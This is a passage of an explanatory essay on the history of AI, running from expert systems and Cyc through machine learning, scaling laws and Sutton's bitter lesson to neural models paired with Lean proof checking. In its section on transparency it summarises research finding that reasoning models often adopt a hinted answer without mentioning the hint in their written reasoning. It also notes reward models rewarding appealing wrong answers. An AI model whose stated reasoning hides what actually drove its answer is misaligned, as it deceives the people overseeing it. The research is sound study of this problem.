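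In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. He and Feigenbaum hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. By the time Lenat died in 2023, the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and the knowledge base held tens of millions of statements, but reading still could not replace entering knowledge by hand.

Cyc had some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database searches. But Cycorp, the company that Lenat set up to continue the project, published few tests that would let outsiders judge how much common sense Cyc had. One outside test was Project Halo, which Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, ran in the early 2000s. Three teams, including one from Cycorp, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, at a cost of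 about $10,000 a page, and their programs then answered new exam questions. The programs did roughly well enough for a middling pass in an American advanced high-school exam. Cycorp's program scored lowest, although it had the largest store of general knowledge.

Lenat replied to his critics that people learn things close to what they already know, so a program must know a great deal before it can learn much by reading, and someone has to enter that knowledge by hand. Near the end of his life, in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he also argued that language models give plausible answers that nobody can fully trust, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning. Language models are strong evidence against the first claim, because they have acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-built base, but the problem of trusting their answers remains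 unsolved.

Cyc took several times as much work as Lenat had estimated and did not produce the change he predicted, so there is little reason to think that another ten million statements would have been enough. This does not prove that people can't write common sense down, because Lenat could always say that Cyc needed more statements.

### The boom of the 1980s and its end

While Lenat's team was entering knowledge by hand, a commercial boom began and ended. Gaines recalls that the field's main international conference in 1985 drew more than 7,500 people and felt like a rock concert. He reproduces a projection from that year in which annual sales of AI products rise from $719 million in 1985 to over $4.2 billion in 1990, and sales of expert systems rise from $74 million to $810 million.

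Some researchers were already worried. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, recorded a panel discussion from the previous year about the fear that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. (The first author is Drew McDermott of Yale. John McDermott, who built XCON, was also on the panel.)

They had some grounds for concern. Software Memories, written by an analyst who followed the industry, reports that Teknowledge, the most heavily promoted of the start-ups, used a wine adviser with about 40 rules as its standard demonstration. When the analyst suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) still described its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. *The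 Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) was much more positive, with a chapter on cost savings and quality control that covers companies such as IBM and Toyota. The two accounts are hard to compare because neither "expert system" nor "in operation" had a fixed meaning, but the builders of a working system had little reason to understate how many others existed, except perhaps to make their own look more impressive.

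The hardware side of the industry collapsed first. Many developers used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. "AI computers" made up about half of the projected market for 1985. Sales of Lisp machines collapsed from about 1987 because ordinary workstations could run Lisp nearly as well for much less money. The collapse is very little evidence about whether rules were a good way to build intelligent programs, since the same rules could run on the cheaper machines. Personal computers also changed the market. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* explains that they let business departments build their own applications without going through the company's computing staff.

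The software companies had problems that came from the method itself. Software Memories lists three: rules were hard to debug and maintain, the programs could not use large amounts of data, and their developers assumed that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. By 2000, according to Gaines, Teknowledge had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million. Most of the companies that had made the expert-system shells on a list of more than 60 no longer existed.

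Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the same period. The government had launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that would make logical inferences in parallel at great speed, and hoped these machines would hold conversations, translate and give expert advice. The project cost roughly $400 million. By 1992 its researchers had built fast parallel machines, but nothing close to the hoped-for conversation and translation, and ordinary computers had improved so much that there was hardly any market for special ones. This result is stronger evidence against the idea that faster inference would produce intelligence than against Feigenbaum's view, since he had always considered knowledge more important than inference.

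### Did expert systems fail or become ordinary software?

Gaines attributes the apparent failure of expert systems to what he calls the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie: once people understand how a program solves a problem, they stop calling it AI and treat it as normal computing. One of his examples is NEXPERT, an expert-system shell from Neuron Data. The company later became Blaze Software, and firms used its tools to manage "business rules", the written policies that their software applies to matters such as sales and pricing.

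He also describes a system that monitored fermentation tanks at the drug company Eli Lilly. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box", after an experienced employee whose conclusions it matched. It saved Phil 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

Gaines helped to found a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition, so he was not a neutral judge, and the Michie effect can make almost any disappointing technology look like a hidden success. But the continued use of written rules is easy to confirm. Oracle documents business software in which a manufacturer defines "assembly inclusion rules" for configuring products, much as XCON configured computers. DriveWorks sells software for a similar purpose and describes manufacturers collecting knowledge from spreadsheets, emails and engineers and turning it into rules. The DriveWorks description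 is marketing and doesn't show how many manufacturers do this, but the method is still on the market.

Expert systems succeeded as a way of writing certain kinds of software but failed as a route to general AI. Rules have lasted mostly in jobs where people had already settled them, such as which parts fit together or who qualifies for a discount, and where someone is paid to keep them current. A program can do such a job without common sense as long as a person handles the unusual cases.

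## How does a machine learn what nobody has written down?

People who sort day-old chicks by sex are quick and accurate, but they can't say what they are looking for. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Denny Brown of Teknowledge describes how they train a newcomer. The newcomer guesses, and the expert answers only "right" or "wrong". After enough chicks the guesses are good, though neither person has stated a rule. Machine learning gets around Polanyi's problem in much the same way. It needs cases, the right answer for each, and a procedure that adjusts the program when its answer is wrong.

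### One training step

In the invented infection case, a doctor wants to know whether a gut bacterium is causing a patient's blood infection. This time nobody writes any rules. The hospital has records of past patients, each labeled 1 if the laboratory eventually found a gut bacterium and 0 if it didn't. Each record also lists two findings, whether the infection seemed to start in the gut and whether the patient had recently had abdominal surgery, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

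Logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, gives each finding a weight and adds up a score:

score = bias + (gut weight × gut finding) + (surgery weight × surgery finding)

The bias is a number that goes into every patient's score, whatever the findings. A second formula turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a large positive score gives nearly 100%, and a large negative score gives nearly 0%.

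Both weights and the bias start at 0. The first patient has both findings, and the label is 1.

1. The score is 0, so the model's probability is 0.5.
2. The error is the label minus the probability: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. Each weight changes by step size × error × finding. With a step size of 1, both weights rise by 0.5. The bias follows the same rule, as if it had a finding that was always 1, so it rises by 0.5 too.
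4. The same patient now scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is about 82%.

The loss measures how wrong the model is. Here it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the step reduced it from 0.69 to 0.20. The rule in step 3 comes from calculus, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

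A step size of 1 is much too large in practice. Suppose the next patient has had surgery, but the infection did not start in the gut and the label is 0. The model gives this patient a probability of 73%, so the error is −0.73, and both the surgery weight and the bias drop to −0.23. The first patient's probability then falls back to 51%, which reverses nearly all the improvement from the first step. Programmers therefore take small steps, usually average the error over a batch of records, and go through the records many times until the weights almost stop changing.

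Nobody has to choose a 0.7 or a 0.4, as the experts did for MYCIN's rules. Training also sets the weights jointly, which deals with much of Adams's objection about overlapping evidence. If the two findings nearly always occur together, they end up sharing the weight that one of them would have had alone. (Graham's spam filter did not have this advantage, because it worked out each word's probability separately.)

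If a model is given 300 facts about each of only fifty patients, including bed numbers and the first letters of surnames, it can almost certainly find weights that fit all fifty labels. Some of those weights will reflect coincidences and make its predictions for new patients worse. This is called overfitting. The loss on the training records can't reveal it, because that loss keeps falling. To detect it, developers use a held-out test set, like the one Sahami and colleagues used for junk mail. The test is reliable only if they use it sparingly, because repeatedly changing the model until the test result looks good fits the model to the test set too.

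### Neural networks and backpropagation

Logistic regression can only add up evidence. No weights could express a pattern in which either finding alone points to a gut bacterium but both together point to something else, because if each finding is enough to push the score above zero, the two together push it higher. A programmer could notice the pattern and add a third finding, "exactly one of the two", but that is close to writing a rule.

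A neural network can form such a combination without the programmer's help. It has one or more layers of hidden units between the findings and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and, in a common design, outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Without a step like this, several layers could compute nothing more than a single weighted sum can.

Training is harder, though, because the records contain the right output for each patient but not the right value for a hidden unit. Backpropagation solves this by working back from the error at the output. The smallest possible network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, the hidden unit's value is 0.5. Multiplying that by a second weight of 2 gives a score of 1, which converts to a probability of 73%. If the label is 1, the error is 0.27.

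1. The output weight rises by the error times the hidden unit's value: 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.13.
2. The error passes back through the old output weight: 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. This is the hidden unit's share of the error.
3. The earlier weight rises by that share times the input: 0.54 × 1 = 0.54.

The weights are now about 2.13 and 1.04, and the probability is about 90%. In a deeper network, step 2 repeats layer by layer. One backward sweep yields an adjustment for every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward sweep takes about twice as much computation as producing the output.

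Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, at the height of the expert-system boom, but there was little data to train on. At the 2018 meeting, Reid Smith of Schlumberger said his projects never had enough labelled examples. Feigenbaum remembered one medical program with 400 rules and about 215 cases, each with the doctor's explanation. He said his team had wanted a "gold bar" from the expert, with all the judgement in one package, while machine learning collects "gold dust" and needs perhaps 100,000 grains.

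### Speech and translation

Speech recognition was one of the first large fields where learning from data beat hand-coded knowledge. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls that many entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others relied on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats a recording as evidence of a sequence of sounds that the program can't observe directly. It stores how likely each sound is to follow another and how likely each sound is to produce a given acoustic measurement. Training estimates both sets of probabilities from recordings, and the recogniser then uses them to search for the most probable words.

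Sutton compresses the history a little. Harpy, the most successful program of that competition, searched a network that its builders had compiled from a hand-written grammar and pronunciations. The statistical methods took over during the following decade.

Sound alone is often not enough to identify the words. Brown's example was "In mud eels are, in clay none are", which most people can't make out at normal speed until they know what is coming. Speech recognisers had the same difficulty, so their builders added a language model, which at the time was little more than a table of how often one word followed another in a large collection of text.

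Translation followed in the late 1980s, when IBM researchers trained a program on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. The program has no dictionary, so at the start of training it treats every English word in a sentence as an equally likely match for every French word in its translation. But "maison" repeatedly appears in the French versions of sentences that contain "house", while the words around it vary. The program raises the probability of that pair, recounts with the new probabilities, and repeats the process.

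The evidence here is mostly recollection and includes no error rates. One participant repeated a well-worn joke in the field about a speech group that did better the more linguists it fired. Feigenbaum's testimony deserves more weight because he had spent his career arguing that expert knowledge was the key. He said that a huge supply of translated text had solved translation, which computational linguists had not been able to do.

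### ImageNet, 2012

Contestants in the ImageNet image-recognition competition had about 1.2 million labelled photographs, in 1,000 categories, to train their programs on. A program could make five guesses per test image, and the image counted as an error if all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winners had used some extra ImageNet pictures, but their version without them still had an error rate of 16.4%.

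The runner-up also learned to classify images, but it used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch. The Toronto network learned both the features and the classification from the pixels. So the result counts against hand-designed features more than against hand-written rules, which researchers in this field had mostly abandoned already.

The network had about 60 million weights, far more than the number of training images, so overfitting was a serious danger. Its builders shifted and mirrored the images at random to add variety. In part of the network, they also switched off half the units at random in each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s. Training took under a week on two consumer graphics chips, which are good at the arithmetic used in neural networks.

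### Pretraining and breadth

ImageNet still depended on people to label its pictures. A model that learns by predicting the next word in a text doesn't need people to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer.

Training a language model repeats this exercise at every position in a very large body of writing. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments) a probability of coming next. The loss is calculated as in the infection case. If the text runs "a stiff neck" and the network gave "neck" a probability of 50%, the loss at that position is 0.69, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make "neck" more probable there. The usual design since 2017 has been the transformer, a network that computes, for each position, how much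 to draw on each earlier token.

This first stage, called pretraining, gave language models a breadth that earlier learned systems lacked. Graham's filter was trained only to separate spam from other mail. Predicting the next token draws on grammar in one place, and on chemistry, family relationships or the conventions of a programming language in another. Kaplan and colleagues chose language partly because people can express most reasoning tasks in it, and partly because there is so much of it. Their training set came from 20.3 million web documents. When they tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on web text, so the models were improving at more than one kind of writing.

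Predicting Wikipedia text well doesn't show that a model can do a task on request. GPT-3 provided some evidence of that ability in 2020. Users could include a few worked examples of a new task in their prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly, with no change to its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader shift, with more of the learning now taking place while a model is in use.

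### Training by feedback

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers therefore train it further on answers people have written, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable, so no one has to supply the correct output.

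For ordinary conversation, the reward usually starts with people, who compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train another network to predict those choices, and it then scores far more answers than people could read. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The weakness is that the reward measures what raters like, so a wrong answer can score well if it appeals to them.

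In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each problem sixteen times. If four attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, these differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason it comes after pretraining.

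Reinforcement learning at first took up a small share of the computing used to train a model. Khatri and colleagues report that it used 3.75% as much computing as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and that OpenAI increased its computing for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

ImageNet had suggested that more data and computing would help. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens, and found that the loss followed power laws. For model size N, with plenty of data, the law is

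L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The loss also falls as a power of the amount of computing, with an exponent of only 0.05, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. These gains are small, but they were steady over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

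Their advice on spending a larger budget turned out to be wrong. With ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally. Their law has a separate term for each:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

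Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text.

They tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher, with about the same computing budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the law's constants, and applying the revised formula to both models shows where Gopher's budget went.

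| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, including a floor of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, despite a seemingly trivial difference in total loss. It scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The laws predict loss, but a change in loss is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities will change.

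Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the step size shrinks during a training run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs and taken readings partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds another explanation. Kaplan's team used small models and left out the token tables when counting their size. Simulating Chinchilla's law under the same conditions gives almost exactly Kaplan's result.

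The 2022 paper had a mistake as well. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered its data by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that one of the paper's three estimates implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected estimate is about 20, in line with the paper's other two methods, so the main finding still holds.

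Developers no longer treat 20 as a target and now deliberately train small models for longer, because small models are cheaper to run. The law also assumes that every token is new, but Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that computing is outgrowing the supply of good text. Some repetition is nearly harmless. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) puts the increase in loss from up to four passes over the same text at about 0.5%. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some point, more repetition does harm and a larger model is a better use of the money. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the 2022 formula cannot represent overfitting, because it assumes that more training always helps.

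Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to study it and found that the share of problems solved rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The early part of a run predicted the rest well. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours matched the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such forecasts reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used to fit the curve, but less reliable in coding and planning. This is useful for planning a training run, but the pretraining laws extrapolate much further. Even the pretraining laws are summaries of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local rather than as a universal theorem.

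### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published his essay in March 2019, before any of these laws. He argued from the history of the field:

1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge of a task into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
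4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computing.

Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed for today's machines will look clever for about as long as a research project lasts. Then a cruder method that can use a thousand times more computing will outperform it. The lesson is bitter because the people who understood the task best see their methods beaten.

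His cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. They support his view, but he chose them after the results were known, and in each, a program could get either a huge number of examples or a clear score for every attempt. He doesn't discuss tasks where both are scarce. Better evidence came later, when language models improved for years largely through more text and computing, as one would expect from his essay.

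The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human effort had only shifted to other tasks. The networks that won at image recognition were convolutional, meaning their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also design the training procedure, choose the data and write the labels, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. He thought networks made mistakes where their designers had built in too little. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which no person would do, since stop signs are red.

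Convolution is no longer a good example, because transformers have much less built-in knowledge of images and since 2020 have matched convolutional networks when they have enough pictures to train on. But the history of language models supports his main point. Kaplan and colleagues took their web pages from links that Reddit users had given at least three net votes, so thousands of people's judgements of what was worth reading went into the data. Developers trained oversized models for two years before somebody found a flaw in the advice they were following. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, doing one part of the arithmetic with more digits raised the highest achievable share of problems solved from 52% to 61%, which no extra computing under the old settings would have achieved.

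Sutton and Brooks can both be right, because people still put a great deal of ingenuity into learned systems, but less of it is knowledge of one particular task. Digital's engineers had to keep revising XCON's rules for a single company's catalogue, while a better training method can improve a model's performance on many tasks at once. This large practical advantage is why the knowledge acquisition bottleneck did not stop learned systems as it stopped Cyc.

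Brooks also complained that people learn from a handful of examples while a machine needs a vast number, "so something is missing". Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of twenty, while Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words, nearly 7,000 times as many.

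## What distinguishes the two approaches, and which systems combine them?

The two approaches differ in how much data they need. MYCIN's builders needed about 500 rules and the time of some specialists, not the trillion words of text that a large language model might be trained on. The table lists other differences between a typical expert system of the 1980s and a large language model, the examples most people have in mind.

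| | Expert system | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | Experts state it and programmers write it down | Training on text, on people's feedback and on automatically checked answers |
| How the system stores it | As separate rules and facts that a person can read | Across billions of weights, with no single place for most facts |
| How people find and correct a mistake | They trace the rules that fired, edit the faulty one and rerun old cases | They collect examples of the failure, train again or change the instructions, and retest widely |
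| Unfamiliar cases | Often no answer, or a bad one, just outside the rules | Usually a plausible answer, which may be wrong with no outward sign |
| Explanation | The actual chain of rules, without the reasons behind them | A fluent account in words, which may not match the computation |
| What anyone can guarantee | That the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right | Very little in general; testers can measure error rates on particular kinds of case |
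| Cost to build | Years of experts' and programmers' time | Data, chips, electricity and a large research staff |
| Cost to maintain | Constant rewriting as facts change and rules interact | Retraining, which can upset behaviour that used to be fine |

Most of these entries are tendencies with exceptions, and the exceptions matter most for explanation.

### Transparent rules and black boxes

MYCIN could print the rules behind its advice, which is how expert systems got their reputation for transparency. William Clancey found the limits of that transparency when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule that stops the program from recommending tetracycline for a child under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing teeth and stains them. Without the reason, a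 student has to memorise the rule and can't tell when a doctor should break it, for instance if the child has a life-threatening infection that nothing else will treat.

How hard a system is to understand probably depends as much on how many parts interact as on whether people wrote those parts or the system learned them. Anyone could read any one of XCON's 6,200 rules, but its programmers still lost track of how the rules affected each other. Graham's spam filter, though learned, was a table that a patient person could check by hand.

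A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is more text from the same network and need not describe how the network got the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how the model had done the sum, its explanation was the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, presumably because the texts it learned from explain addition that way. The tracing is laborious, and the team said it gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

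Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks more like one of MYCIN's traces. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can rely on this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

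Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The hints were also easy to use without any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried hints that took several steps to work out and found that models nearly always showed their use of the hint. So a written chain of reasoning is fairly good evidence of how a model solved a problem that it couldn't solve without intermediate steps, but poor evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

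### What rules guarantee

Rules only partly deserve their reputation for certainty. MYCIN followed its rules exactly and still gave bad advice when it recommended two weeks of tetracycline for cholera. To find out whether it prescribed well, Yu and colleagues had to test it on cases and have people judge the results, as they would have with a learned model.

A stronger guarantee needs a complete written statement of what counts as a correct result, and a proof that the program always meets it. People can write such a statement for a mathematical theorem and for some kinds of software, but nobody has one for good medical treatment.

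### Some hard cases

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a verdict. It reads like a set of IF–THEN rules, but a program can learn one from records. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with infections, 50 of them caused by a gut bacterium. Guessing the same answer for everyone would be right 50 times. Suppose also that 40 of the patients had recently had surgery, and a gut bacterium caused 36 of their infections. It caused 14 of the other 60 infections and not the remaining 46. Guessing a gut bacterium only for the surgery patients would therefore be right 36 + 46 = 82 times. The program tests every available question this way (usually with a subtler measure of improvement), keeps the best one, and repeats this within each group.

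Learned rules can be better than an expert's. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) gave a program descriptions of 290 plants, from which it learned rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. On 340 other plants, its first choice was correct 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for rules the researchers had obtained by interviewing a plant pathologist. From the rules alone, a reader would have had trouble telling which set the program had learned.

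*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Pathfinder was a belief network (also called a Bayesian network), so it worked with probabilities, as a learned model might, but a specialist supplied thousands of them from his own judgement.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) describes the chess machine of that name, which examined well over 100 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. The team chose the features and set most of their values by hand, with some automatic tuning, so Deep Blue was mostly a written system.

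AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also searched, but it used learned networks to guide the search. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), one network learned to suggest moves by training on about 30 million positions from games between strong players. Another learned to estimate who was winning by training on games the program played against itself. Programmers wrote the search procedure and the rules of Go.

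The last case is a language model with written instructions, such as a chatbot given the three spam rules from the beginning. A learned network processes the rules along with the message and usually produces an answer that fits them, whereas an inference engine would apply them mechanically. The chatbot will probably catch "Dear Freind", which an exact match would miss. It may also let through a "Dear Friend" letter that is plainly from a friend. Whoever wrote the rules might be pleased with both results but couldn't have been sure of either in advance.

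The essential difference is whether people decided the system's content or a training procedure set it from data. Using rules or numbers doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because the soybean program learned rules and Pathfinder's specialist wrote numbers. Search doesn't distinguish them either, since Deep Blue and AlphaGo both use it, and neither does how easy the system is to read.

A practical test is to pick one rule or number in a system and ask where it came from. The 0.8 in MYCIN's Rule 37 came from a physician's judgement, while Graham's filter calculated its 0.97 for "sex" from two collections of mail. The test applies to each part of a system separately. In AlphaGo, the networks are learned, but people wrote in the rules of Go. Brooks would object that people also choose the data and design the training, which is true, but they don't choose the resulting values, such as the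 0.97.

### A learned model proposes and Lean checks

A hybrid system joins learned parts with hand-written rules, search or formal checking. Researchers often call it "neuro-symbolic" if the learned part is a neural network. AlphaGo is one example. The clearest recent examples are in mathematics, where a language model proposes a proof and a program called Lean checks it.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Its chief architect, de Moura, in *Lean* (2026), describes a small trusted "kernel", the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Take a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

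1. A number is even if it equals 2 times a whole number, so the two numbers are 2j and 2k.
2. Their sum is 2j + 2k.
3. By the distributive law, 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
4. Since j + k is a whole number, the sum is even.

If a language model wrote 2jk in the third step, the two sides wouldn't match and Lean would reject the proof, however persuasive the rest of it looked. Lean's kernel, like MYCIN's inference engine, applies written rules mechanically, but it doesn't have to find the proof.

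Finding the proof is the hard part. A program could in principle list every possible proof until it reached the right one, but as Klainerman explains in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), this is usually hopelessly slow. With 100 options at each of 20 steps, there would be 10⁴⁰ sequences to try. A learned model that narrowed the choice to three options at each step would leave about 3.5 billion. (The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of what the learned part contributes.)

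Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that its developers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the program on them by reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only 5 of the 609 human contestants had solved.

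The next year DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that doesn't depend on Lean, and it solved five problems. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove anything that isn't already in Lean's library, whereas Deep Think can use a known theorem. So a system can solve hard problems without formal checking, which takes extra time. The main advantage of formal checking is that people don't have to take the answer on trust.

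The method also works on some software. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can check only some inputs.

### What a Lean check leaves open

A proof that Lean accepts may still not prove the result named in its title. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three ways this can happen. The author may have added an axiom, which is assumed rather than proved, or used a shortcut such as the command "sorry", which lets an unproved step through. The formal statement may also differ from the conjecture people had in mind. Lean can list a proof's axioms on request, but a person has to read the statement to check that it matches the conjecture.

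Shortcuts caused an odd incident in September 2026, just after Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Claude had written the 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a project to prove the theorem in Lean, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

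Days later the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof a few lines long, which Lean also appeared to accept. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text. The function's logical definition returned an empty string where the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could then "prove" that an empty string was not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. The list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler, but someone had to read the list to notice this.

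### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI, each result took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro.

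About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so only those are hybrid in the strict sense. The rest are written arguments that people have to check.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised fourteen more. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean catches this kind of error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some to have errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that he was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

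A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, thought seven of them relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof.

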